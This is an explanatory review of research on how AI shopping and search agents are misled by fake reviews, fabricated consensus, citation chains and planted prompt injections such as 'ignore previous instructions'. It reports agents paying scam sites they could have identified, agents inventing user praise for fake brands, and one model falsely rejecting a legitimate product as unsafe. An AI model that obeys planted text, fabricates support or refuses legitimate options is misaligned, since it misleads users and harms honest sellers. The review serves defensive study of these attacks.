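The attack succeeded in 92% of cases with Qwen-3, 79% with GPT-4o, 74% with GPT-5.1, 67% with Llama-3.1, 16% with Gemini-3 and 5% with Claude-4.5. Some of the planted text was false evidence, but some posed as a message from the user or directly told the agent to ignore its budget, so these rates don't measure the effect of false reviews alone. A filter trained to find malicious instructions cut the rate to 8% for GPT-5.1 and 13% for GPT-4o, which suggests that instructions accounted for much of the attack's success. The filter had no effect on the low rates for Gemini-3 and Claude-4.5.

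### Believing a claim and failing to spot a lie

Most of these experiments measure how agents respond to claims they have no reason to doubt. Buecheler and colleagues stipulate that every claim in their audit is true of the product, so an agent that pays 13% more for a best seller has made no factual mistake. It may even be right to pay more, since 10,000 customers are some evidence of quality. The price-equivalent therefore shows how much a seller could gain from a lie that the agent believes, but not how often the agent would fail to detect the lie, because the trials included no false claims.

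Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) tested how false reviews affect people more directly in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*. They asked 10,000 people in the UK to choose one of five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon. Participants had a chance to receive the product they chose, which gave them a reason to choose well. The consumer organisation Which? had rated one product a "Best Buy" and warned against another, but the site did not show these verdicts.

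With honest reviews, about 11% of people chose the bad product. Inflated star ratings raised this to about 16%, and fake written reviews raised it further to about 22%. Sloppy fakes, including some that admitted the seller had paid for them, worked about as well as the others. People who distrusted reviews were less affected, but frequent online shoppers were more affected, so experience doesn't seem to protect people. Inflated stars and fake reviews cost people an estimated 12 cents per dollar spent, far more than the 1% that Gandhi and colleagues estimated for Amazon, partly because everyone in the affected groups in this study saw a bad product with fake praise.

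A warning with advice on spotting fake reviews reduced the share of people who chose the bad product by 23% and the overall loss by 44%. Fake reviews mislead people too, so an agent can make some mistakes and still do better than its user.

The closest equivalent for agents is *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests them on whole websites. The researchers rebuilt 363 scam sites, including fake shops and investment platforms, so that agents could use them safely. They gave agents ordinary tasks on these sites and counted an agent as deceived if it took the final step, such as paying. Each site showed a sign of fraud before that step. On about half of the sites, the researchers added the sign because the original had none, which may have made those scams easier to detect.

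The share of tasks in which agents were deceived ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across all six models, agents complied with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a crypto wallet. The same agents completed nearly all tasks on 53 legitimate sites.

When asked whether a site was legitimate, the agents identified 97% of these scams, including 95% of the sites that had deceived them earlier. In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Agents often justified going ahead by pointing to the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay an unexpected fee. Much of the problem is therefore that agents don't apply what they know during a task.

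The effect of a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams supports this explanation. In tests on three of the models, the warning cut the deception rate by 24 percentage points, from around 25%. It also reduced the share of tasks completed on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference.

Wu and colleagues also removed fake reviews, trust seals and team pages from some of the scam sites. Deception rose by 5 points, which could be chance, so the test gives no evidence that these features were winning the agents over. The result doesn't contradict the shopping experiments, because each agent started on a single scam site and had no competing products to compare. Reviews may strongly influence which product an agent picks but have little effect on whether it trusts the shop.

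Few of the deceived agents looked for more information. After the sign of fraud appeared, they typically took the final step within two actions, and they opened a page with reviews, terms, contact details or company information in only 13 of 492 cases. Two models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash, were explicitly allowed to consult other websites, but neither did so in any of 100 attempts.

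## How several fake sources create false agreement

Checking a second website before paying makes an agent safer only if somebody else wrote that website. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from March 2026, in which a Chinese consumer-protection programme invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and posted fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. The pages seemed to confirm each other, but they all came from one campaign. This is *fabricated consensus*, in which several sources controlled by one party appear to reach the same conclusion independently.

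### What agreement is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of agreement. In its odds form, it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | good product) / P(evidence | bad product)

Suppose a good product gets a positive review with probability 0.6, and a bad product gets one with probability 0.4. One positive review then multiplies the odds that the product is good by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the reviewers write independently, each further positive review has the same effect, so ten multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An agent that began at even odds would then be 98% sure that the product is good.

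Now suppose there is a 5% chance that someone fabricated the whole batch to be positive, whatever the product's quality.

P(ten positive | good) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.0557

P(ten positive | bad) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0501

The ratio is only about 1.1, so the agent should raise its probability that the product is good from 50% to 53%. A small chance of fraud matters this much because even a good product would get ten genuine positive reviews in a row only 0.6% of the time. Once the agent has seen ten positive reviews out of ten, the probability that the batch is fake rises from 5% to about 94%.

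In this example, the multiplier peaks at about 2.3 with four positive reviews, then falls back towards 1 as more are added. Seven positive reviews and three negative ones would be better evidence than ten positive ones. They would multiply the odds by about 5, because the fabricated batch never contains a complaint, though a careful forger would include a few.

The calculation also assumes that good and bad products are equally likely to have fake reviews. If the chance were 5% for bad products and 2% for good ones, ten positive reviews would cut the odds roughly in half.

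Real sources are often partly dependent, like two reviewers who have read the same press release. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much extra reports from one source add when each report is right 65% of the time. If the correlation between the reports' accuracy is 0.3, a second agreeing report adds about half as much as an independent one, and a third report adds 18% as much. At a correlation of 0.6, the second adds 24% as much and the third 3%, and exact copies add nothing.

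The researchers then gave models sets of six reports and told them exactly how much the reports depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest models tested, gave the correct probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three fully dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones. When the researchers described the dependence only in words, Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 32% of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 44%, though no model could have been exact every time without the numbers. The best models can do this arithmetic, but a shopping agent isn't told how closely the reviews it reads depend on each other.

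### SearchGEO

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they have to judge this for themselves. The test, SearchGEO, was published in June and has 44 questions, split evenly between health, finance, law and consumer technology. The questions include which supplement to take, which fund to choose and which password manager to install. For each one, the researchers invented a brand that an attacker would want the agent to recommend.

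The agents ran their own searches. Software between the agent and the search engine returned saved Google results, with fake pages replacing the first result or the first three. Follow-up searches on other subjects went to the live web and returned no fake pages. An attack counted as successful if the final answer recommended the invented brand, even if it added a caution, such as advice to consult a professional. Without fake pages, the 13 models never recommended an invented brand in 572 runs.

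Each model faced 264 attacks. The success rate averaged 13.4% and ranged from 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% against GPT-5.4 mini to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. These rates combine attacks that almost never worked with some that often did.

| What the attacker planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with an instruction to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
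| Hidden text with a false fact | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0% |
| A false search preview for a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One page with forged expertise | 14.2% | 27.3% | 9.1% |
| Three fake sources that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% | 2.3% |
| Three fake sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% | 29.5% |

Finance was the hardest domain to corrupt. Three agreeing sources succeeded in 10.5% of finance trials, compared with 38.5% in consumer technology and 42% in law. But Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's brand in 24% of all its finance trials.

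### Distinct sources and repeated ones

Three fake sources could work better than one because they seem to agree or because the agent reads the same claim more often. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues varied the number of fake sources shown to Gemini 3 Flash. With one, two and three distinct sources, the attack succeeded in 39%, 55% and 77% of trials. Repeating a single source two or three times left the success rate roughly flat. Moving the three distinct sources to the middle or bottom of the results made no significant difference.

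This test covered one model and about 44 questions per setting. The type of page also varied, since the repeated source was a page with forged expertise and the distinct sources were a mix of other types. The same three-source attack succeeded 73% of the time in the main experiment, so differences of a few points mean little, but the rise from 39% to 77% is too large to dismiss as that kind of variation.

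But repetition can persuade a model if each copy carries a different name. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by one or more news reports from invented outlets. The table shows the share of claims that three of the models each accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
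|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 64% |
| Three identical copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 61% |
| Three identical copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 76% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% |
| Three identical copies, three outlets, with a note that they are one wire story | 74% | 82% | 0% |

Llama 3.2 rejected copies from a single outlet but accepted most of the claims when the same text appeared under three names. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significantly more likely to believe three copies than one report, but three different wordings persuaded it every time. It was the only one of these models to use the note about the wire story. All three models are small or old by late 2026 standards, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models strongly discount exact repetitions, and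 that a claimed origin changes a claim's weight even if nothing confirms it.

An attacker can therefore reword each page and sign it with a different name so that repeated claims aren't given less weight. Language models make this easy. Honest publishing also produces false agreement. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues matched 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. The copies were mostly due to news agencies and shared ownership.

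### Sources that cite one another

In a *citation chain*, one fake page presents a finding, a second page cites it, and a third cites both. An agent that follows the references will find that the cited pages exist and make matching claims. But all the support comes from the first page, so the other two should not make the agent more confident that the finding is true.

Citation chains were the most effective attack in SearchGEO. Kimi K2.6 recommended the invented brand in 2% of trials when three sources merely agreed and in 30% when they cited one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that most models need an apparent authority as well as agreement before they recommend an unfamiliar brand.

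Links between fake pages also affect what an agent reads next. *EcoGEO* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) built a fake buying guide that linked to a fake official site, reviews, expert articles, news reports, forum threads and social media posts. Agents running on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.6-27B recommended the fictional product more often than when the attacker had improved only one page. If an agent tried to check the product by searching for its name, the simulated search engine returned only the attacker's pages, since nobody else had written about a product that didn't exist.

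Checking references is difficult even on ordinary marketing pages. *GEO-Flag* (2026) used a detector to estimate that about 9% of the pages returned by Google Search and Gemini's search tool were optimised for AI answers. On those pages, 69% of the citations pointed to sources that had little editorial accountability or were hard for readers to inspect.

### Answers that shift without a recommendation

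An attack can change an agent's advice even if the agent doesn't recommend the invented brand. For example, the answer might repeat some of the attacker's claims or mention the brand as something people discuss. To measure this, Chen and colleagues had a judge model score each answer from 0 (in line with a correct reference answer) to 1 (fully in line with the attacker's aim). They then subtracted the score the same agent received on the same question without fake pages.

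Among the citation-chain attacks that won no recommendation, 15% still moved the answer by at least 0.3, compared with 9–10% for agreeing sources and forged expertise. The figure was under 3% for hidden text and false previews, which hardly ever worked, and some of that is probably chance variation. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved by at least 0.3 in 3% of attacks, close to the rate for hidden text and false previews.

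Finance had the fewest outright recommendations but the most partial shifts, 75 out of 183. A partial shift could matter more to an agent with a brokerage account than to a person reading advice, because the agent may turn a slightly more favourable view into a slightly larger order.

Asking a model to check its own answer may not reveal the problem. On consumer technology questions where the attack had succeeded, models gave their own answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while an outside judge that didn't know about the attack gave them 0.30.

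### Different ways to resist, and the cost of distrust

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini were the most resistant models in SearchGEO. Sonnet flagged some results as possibly coordinated and answered from the rest. GPT-5.4 mini usually searched only once, and Chen and colleagues think it relied mainly on information from its training. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a 9.1% attack success rate, searched the most, at almost five times per question. Gemini 3 Flash searched more often than Sonnet but had the worst result, so more searching does not guarantee safety.

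Prior knowledge helps little with a new kind of product. The researchers also asked the models to recommend *skills*, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities, for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. In each of ten scenarios involving high-stakes tasks such as payroll and trading, three fake sources promoted an invented skill. GPT-5.4 mini recommended the skill and supplied the installation command in all ten. In a wider test with 18 scenarios and three kinds of agent software, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 of the invented skills, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

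But Sonnet also gave no useful answer in any of the ten OpenClaw scenarios when all the search results were genuine. In eight of them, it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini gave a suitable answer in all ten. When the researchers changed four scenarios so that the skill could only read information, Sonnet no longer made these false rejections, but it still gave no useful answer in three of the four.

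The samples are small, and Sonnet made no such false rejections in a few tests with other software. But a 0% attack success rate is less impressive if the model also rejects the real product. An attacker could exploit this by flooding a market with fakes until agents reject every seller in it.

### One altered page

Sonnet had a perfect score in SearchGEO, but not against a different kind of fake. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) saved ten real search results for each of 225 products and services, from phones to restaurants. They replaced the main brand name in some of the pages with an invented one and changed nothing else, so the models read realistic, detailed pages about a brand that didn't exist. The main test was in Chinese, and a smaller English version gave broadly similar results.

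The 12 models recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases when the top three pages were altered. The models' ranking differed greatly from the one in SearchGEO.

| Model | Three agreeing fakes (Chen and colleagues) | Three altered pages (Luo and Chen) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 13% |

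The tests differ in language and products, and the models Luo and Chen tested could not search for more information. The style of the fakes probably matters too. When Luo and Chen invented a page's whole text instead of changing the brand in a real one, 11 models recommended the fake more often, but Sonnet did so less often. Sonnet may be better at detecting invented pages than false names in real ones. A low score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model will resist other fakes.

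A single altered page at the top of the results led the two most vulnerable models to recommend the fake in 27% of cases. In any lower position, the rate was 1–4%. Each additional altered page generally raised the rate, and with three of the ten pages altered, the most vulnerable models recommended the fake more than half the time. Sites where anyone with an account can post supplied 52% of the first results, so the top position is quite open to attackers.

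Fakes succeeded least in markets the models already knew. Models recommended invented restaurants in 82% of cases, but invented phone and computer brands in only 23%. Before showing any web pages, Luo and Chen had asked several models to name brands in each category. The more closely the models' answers matched on the real brands, the less often the fakes succeeded. What a model learned in training acts as another source, which the attacker cannot change by posting a page today.

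Models that accepted a fake often made up more support for it, so a user would see even more agreement than the attacker had fabricated. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both said that users praised an invented screen-protector brand, for example by recommending it often in technical communities, but this praise appeared nowhere in the altered pages. Answers that recommended a fake contained 1.5 to 11 times as many phrases claiming such praise as answers that did not.

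Luo and Chen tested a rule that accepted a brand only if it appeared in at least four of the ten pages. The rule removed 90% of the fakes but also 63% of the legitimate recommendations, because many real products aren't covered that widely. Telling the models to distrust unfamiliar brands and look for corroboration raised the fakes' success rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The researchers think the warning drew the models' attention to a name they would otherwise have ignored. Placing editorial pages first and user-written pages last lowered the fakes' success rate, but only from 50% to 42% in the six models tested.

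### More convincing evidence for the same lie

Bi and colleagues wrote fake pages about invented brands at three levels, keeping the false claim the same but making the evidence for it look stronger at each level. The first level only asserted the claim, often as a personal post. The second worked it into an ordinary guide, ranking or review, and the third added apparent corroboration such as ratings, certificates, test reports and user feedback. Each level had 770 fake pages among about 72,000 real ones. Ten agents answered 120 questions at each level, choosing their own searches and which pages to open.

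The table shows how often an agent recommended the invented brand after seeing it on a fake page. Even a weak recommendation such as "worth considering" counted.

| Model | Plain claim | Claim in an ordinary guide | Claim with apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% | 48% | 47% |
| Kimi-K3 | 38% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27% | 45% | 32% |
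| Simple average of all ten | 43% | 48% | 51% |

The four models in the table are newer than those in SearchGEO, and all ten models that Bi and colleagues tested regularly recommended fakes. The added evidence had a modest effect on their choices, and some models did not follow the pattern. But it made the agents much worse at recognising evidence that was unverifiable or falsely independent. A judge model scored this ability from 0 to 2, and the average fell from 1.02 for plain claims to 0.33 for claims with apparent corroboration. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap".

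They also found that turning reasoning off made Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B more likely to recommend a fake, by 10 and 16 percentage points. Luo and Chen had found that it made Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-4.6V-Flash less likely to do so, by 18 and 9 points. Those models are older and could not look for more evidence while they reasoned. Luo and Chen also found that when a model mentioned a fake and then rejected it, its reasoning was about six times as long as when it accepted one. Brief reasoning may only give a model time to find arguments for the fake.

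Agents seldom looked for evidence outside the attacker's pages. With ordinary instructions, they searched for independent information about the invented brand and opened a new, genuine page in only about 2% of the runs in which they had seen the brand. A warning about planted evidence raised this to 17%, however convincing the fake evidence was. Even with the warning, they recommended the invented brand in 29% of runs with plain claims and in 39% of runs where the claims appeared to be corroborated.

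## False testimony compared with hidden instructions

Most of the fakes described so far misled agents with claims about a product. An attacker can also plant an instruction and hope the agent obeys it. Most defences for agents target such instructions. These defences have improved a great deal, but they do little against a fake review that only makes a claim.

### How a planted instruction takes over

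An indirect prompt injection works because an agent's context mixes the user's request with text from strangers. Suppose a user asks for a dog toy, and the agent opens a listing with a review that tells AI shoppers to buy that toy, whatever the user wanted. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, describe what happens next as

a_t = A(h_t), where h_t = {x, o_1, a_1, …, o_t}

Here x is the user's request, each o is something the agent has observed, such as a web page, and each a is an action it has taken. The agent, A, chooses its next action based on the whole history, h. The request and the review are both text in that history, and the model cannot reliably treat the request as an order and the review as information. If it obeys the review, it puts the wrong toy in the cart. That action becomes part of the history and influences later steps.

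Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) on a Microsoft Bing chatbot that could read the page a user had open. Text planted in the page could make the chatbot write false summaries, insert hidden advertising, suppress other sources or leak information about the user (recounted in Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2024).

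### How common planted instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often such instructions appear on the public web. They searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". After excluding pages that only discussed the attack, they counted 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

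Few of these injections were meant to sell anything. The researchers added cases from two other sources, for a total of 15,387, and more than half of these were meant to disrupt AI systems, for instance by telling them to output random numbers. Many others were written to stop AI companies from reusing a site's content or to expose bots. About 10% were meant to manipulate reputations, including 1,040 that promoted a product or other content and 502 that demanded a positive review.

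Site operators planted 81% of the injections found in the crawl, while comments and other user posts contained 1.8%. About 87% of the full collection was invisible to human visitors. A fake review, by contrast, is visible and looks like the genuine reviews around it.

These counts are a lower bound because the search could find only known phrases and would miss false testimony entirely. They may also be out of date. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Companies also hide instructions in links. *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) cites a Microsoft report that 31 companies had tried to bias AI assistants' recommendations this way.

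### How often agents obey

Most injections on the web fail. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections they had found by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the models received only the page's plain text, because this format removes the markup showing that a passage was hidden. Small models followed 8% of the injections in this format.

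Determined attackers do better than this, so developers test their agents against attacks that adapt. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that such attacks on its browser agent succeeded 12% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 2.4% of the time with improved safeguards. The Decoder reported that none succeeded against the browser agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 across 129 test scenarios, though safeguards were probably switched on. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

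Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the company's budget model has improved too. Comparing developers is difficult. When VentureBeat compared their safety documents after the release of Opus 4.8 in May, OpenAI had published injection results only for connectors, which link a model to outside services, and Google had published none for Gemini 3.

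Injections in product reviews can work far more often on older models. Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the reviews, ratings and seller-written text of a mock shop. They tested two browser agents, each with two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

Attacks that harmed other sellers, for example by distorting reviews or cancelling orders, succeeded most often. Attacks that harmed the user, for example by making unwanted purchases or leaking personal information, succeeded in about half of runs. The agent usually still completed the user's task, so a user who only checked that the order had arrived might never notice the attack.

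### Promoting one seller and discrediting the rest

A seller can use planted text to harm competitors as well as to promote its own products. Nestaas and colleagues built web pages for fictional cameras, books and news sites, and asked AI search engines to search those pages and make recommendations. The systems they tested in 2024, including Bing Copilot, Perplexity and Claude 3 Opus, are now old.

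A hidden instruction on one camera's page made Bing recommend that camera 2.5 times as often as a comparable one. Bing had always recommended both cameras when neither page contained an instruction, so the attack worked by removing the other camera from the answer. When fictional cameras competed with real brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, an instruction raised the fictional cameras' recommendation rate from 34% to 59%, about the same as the real cameras' 58%.

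The instruction could also work from a site other than the seller's. On one site, Nestaas and colleagues planted text that promoted a fictional newspaper hosted on another site and told Bing to leave out the newspaper's rivals. This worked in at most 25% of trials. In 80% of the successful trials, Bing's answer did not mention the page with the instruction, which would make it hard to trace who planted it.

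Every seller has a reason to use such attacks, but all of them can end up worse off. The table uses invented numbers to show how. Each cell gives the chance that an AI search engine recommends a particular seller.

| | Rival plants nothing | Rival plants an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seller plants nothing | 90% | 30% |
| Seller plants an instruction | 95% | 50% |

The seller gains by planting an instruction, whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both plant one, and each ends up with a 50% chance instead of 90%. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Nestaas and colleagues found the same pattern with four competing products. An honest seller always did better by attacking too, but as more sellers attacked, all of them were recommended less often than if nobody had.

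Sellers who plant instructions can all lose because a search engine may recommend several products or none. Planted instructions to consider only one product shorten the list, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when it found several of them. If an agent had to buy exactly one product, one seller would always make the sale, but the user would still be worse off if the choice depended on who wrote the most effective instruction.

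Some of the attacks contained no instructions. Nestaas and colleagues also tested *plugins*, outside tools that a model can choose to call. Ordinary praise in a plugin's description had little effect, but wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its competitors made models choose that plugin. The researchers concluded that a defence against injections might not stop this kind of manipulation.

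### Planted hazard reviews

In *Voluntary Servitude* (November 2026), Zendel, Levy and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack. They wrote 50 requests for each of ten travel services, including diving centres, taxi drivers and cooking classes. For each request, they gave the model a page of reviews and listings. A quarter of the reviews were fake and promoted a fictional company. An attack succeeded if the model recommended that company as its main or only choice.

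In the main attack, the fake reviewers claimed that established companies had put customers in danger, and recommended the fictional company instead. Their reviews count as false evidence because they were written for other travellers and contained no instructions to an AI. In the control tests, the researchers replaced the reviews with other text in the same place on the page.

| Planted text | Attack success rate |
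|---|---|
| Instruction to the agent | 66.0% |
| False report of a hazard | 60.4% |
| False complaint of unethical conduct | 8.2% |
| Plain praise for the fictional company | 6.8% |
| Nothing | 0.7% |

The false hazard reports were nearly as effective as instructions and over seven times as effective as the complaints of misconduct. The researchers used four of the study's six models for these comparisons, but tested plain praise and the unaltered page on three.

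Zendel and colleagues attribute the result to the models' tendency to avoid harm. An agent choosing a diving centre for a family has good reason to rule out any centre with a reported safety problem, even an unconfirmed one, because others are available. When the hazard reports succeeded, the agent had ruled out a legitimate company in 97–99% of cases on four models and 70–75% on the other two. A judge model assigned these labels, and it agreed with a human less closely about the agent's reasoning than about whether the attack had succeeded.

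The researchers also tried fake endorsements from institutions and detailed comparisons of the companies' services, which complicate that explanation.

| Model | False hazard | Fake endorsement | Detailed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 87% | 91% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 79% | 88% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 75% | 76% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 75% | 86% |
| Grok 4.3 | 54% | 68% | 74% |
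| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 4% | 9% |

The detailed comparisons worked better than the hazard reports on four of the six models, although they reported no danger. On the three models that also received plain praise, the comparisons succeeded about 52% of the time on average, against 6.8% for the praise. Hazard reports are therefore one of several effective kinds of false testimony. The effective kinds may all give the agent a specific reason to prefer one company, which plain praise does not.

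Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant model overall, and only hazard reports often worked on it. Its results also varied widely between services. Hazard reports succeeded 53% of the time for jeep tours, taxi drivers and historical tours.

Apart from Grok 4.3, all of these models are small, cheap or old, so the rates may not hold for the best agents of late 2026. But false claims can still mislead newer models. Bi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol recommended invented brands.

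### Why filters for commands miss testimony

Many developers filter web content before the agent reads it, usually with a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. If the attacks in the training data all contain commands, the model learns to recognise commands and can miss a false hazard report, which contains none.

More training on such reports would only help up to a point, because a careful fake can match a true report word for word.

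A shopping agent never needs to obey a review, so it also loses very little by blocking commands. If it blocked hazard reports, it could miss a true warning about a dangerous diving centre, which could be the most important thing on the page.

Zendel and colleagues tested two filters, one from ProtectAI and the commercial Lakera Guard, and estimated how often each attack would succeed behind them:

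success behind the filter = success without a filter × share of planted texts that pass

| Planted text | Passed ProtectAI | Success behind it | Passed Lakera Guard | Success behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False hazard | 100% | 60% | 78% | 47% |
| Instruction | 54% | 36% | 16% | 11% |

With a filter in place, the hazard reports were therefore 1.7 to 4.4 times as effective as instructions. Lakera Guard flagged 22% of the hazard reports, but it also flagged 8% of genuine reviews, so it may have flagged some of the hazard reports by chance.

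The formula treats each planted text as a complete attack. An attacker could post several reviews on a page, and one that passes the filter might be enough, so the true success rates with these filters in place could be higher for both kinds of attack.

### Browsers and search

The researchers also tested four commercial browser agents on a live page with fictional tour companies, running each attack 20 times per agent. Microsoft Edge with Copilot recommended the attacker's company in every trial with the hazard reports and in 20% of trials with instructions. Perplexity's Comet recommended it in 60% of trials with hazard reports and never with instructions. Brave's assistant recommended it in every trial of both attacks.

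OpenAI's Codex browser chose the attacker's company in four of 20 trials with the hazard reports and in none with the instructions, though this difference could be due to chance. All these results come from a single page, but they suggest that planted reviews can still mislead products that partly resist planted instructions.

In those trials, the agent already had the page open. When an agent has to search for information, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the search must first return the fake reviews. Zendel and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on collections of nine or ten pages, two of which contained fake reviews. They compared a search method that matches keywords with one that matches meaning.

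With keyword search, the attack succeeded in 30–57% of cases, depending on whether the model received one, three or five pages. Search by meaning rarely ranked the altered pages near the top, so the attack succeeded in only 1% of cases when the model received one or three pages, but in 31% when it received five. When the model did receive an altered page, it chose the attacker's company 49–66% of the time, in the settings where this happened often enough to measure. When the researchers gave the model the page with the fake reviews directly, it chose that company 98% of the time.

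A better search method can therefore protect an agent even if the agent remains just as easy to fool. The real web has far more competing pages than these collections, so the overall success rates are a poor guide to how often the attack would work there.

### What the attack gained from apparent popularity

Zendel and colleagues also tested whether fake upvotes made the fake reviews more effective. They gave the reviews no upvotes, a few or many, and tested them on Grok 4.3 and the two DeepSeek models. Upvotes changed the success rate by at most 7 percentage points for any kind of review, and by at most 3.4 points for the hazard reports, with no consistent direction.

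The reviewers' claims influenced the models far more than the number of people who seemed to agree with them. The DeepSeek models already chose the attacker's company about 75–88% of the time, so upvotes had limited room to increase that rate. Grok 4.3 chose it less often, but upvotes did not consistently increase its rate either.

The number of fake reviews also had a modest effect. On a page with 120 reviews, the attack succeeded 74% of the time with four fake reviews and 78% with 32. This test covered only jeep tours and two models. The attack almost always succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the comparison depends mainly on Grok 4.3, where the success rate rose from 52% with four fake reviews to 64% with 32. With only 25 requests per setting, that rise could be due to chance.

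Small rating leads and large popularity claims strongly influenced agents in the shopping experiments, but those experiments tested a different kind of social proof. A star rating or sales count describes the product, while an upvote only shows that somebody liked a review. The shopping experiments also compared products that were otherwise nearly identical, so a popularity claim could break a tie. Here, the fake reviews gave the agent a more specific reason to choose.

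The result means that some attacks cost less, because an attacker with a few plausible stories may not need to buy votes. Upvotes could still help a post rank higher in a search, but this test did not measure that effect. Zendel and colleagues' defence is an added instruction to require independent corroboration, which directly addresses unsupported claims.

### When a planted instruction backfires

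Some models ignore a planted instruction and also penalise the brand it promotes. Paeng gave models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds, four of them about the attacker's brand, Edifier. In one of those four, Paeng planted an instruction, persuasive text without an instruction, or both. The persuasive text included an enthusiastic personal story and an unsupported claim to be the best. The table shows how often each model ranked the Edifier earbuds first or second.

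| Model | Original documents | Persuasive text | Instruction | Both, in a longer document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The instruction made GPT-4o mini recommend Edifier more often but made the two larger Claude models recommend it much less often. Paeng calls this the *injection paradox*. Three newer GPT models also recommended Edifier more often when the document contained an instruction. The persuasive text nearly tripled the rate at which Sonnet recommended Edifier, so a model that strongly resists planted commands can still be very susceptible to planted testimony.

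The penalty affected the whole brand. When Paeng replaced the document with one about a different brand, Opus still ranked the Edifier earbuds in its top two 28% of the time, based on the remaining three documents. When the document stayed in with both kinds of planted text, the rate was zero. An instruction planted in an Apple document did not significantly change Edifier's results, so the models weren't treating every document as unreliable.

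Asking the model to be fair did not solve the problem. In one test, Opus had to check each document for planted instructions before recommending products. It found the instruction every time, and in 96% of trials it wrote that it would ignore the manipulation and judge the products on their merits. It then recommended the Edifier earbuds in 4% of trials.

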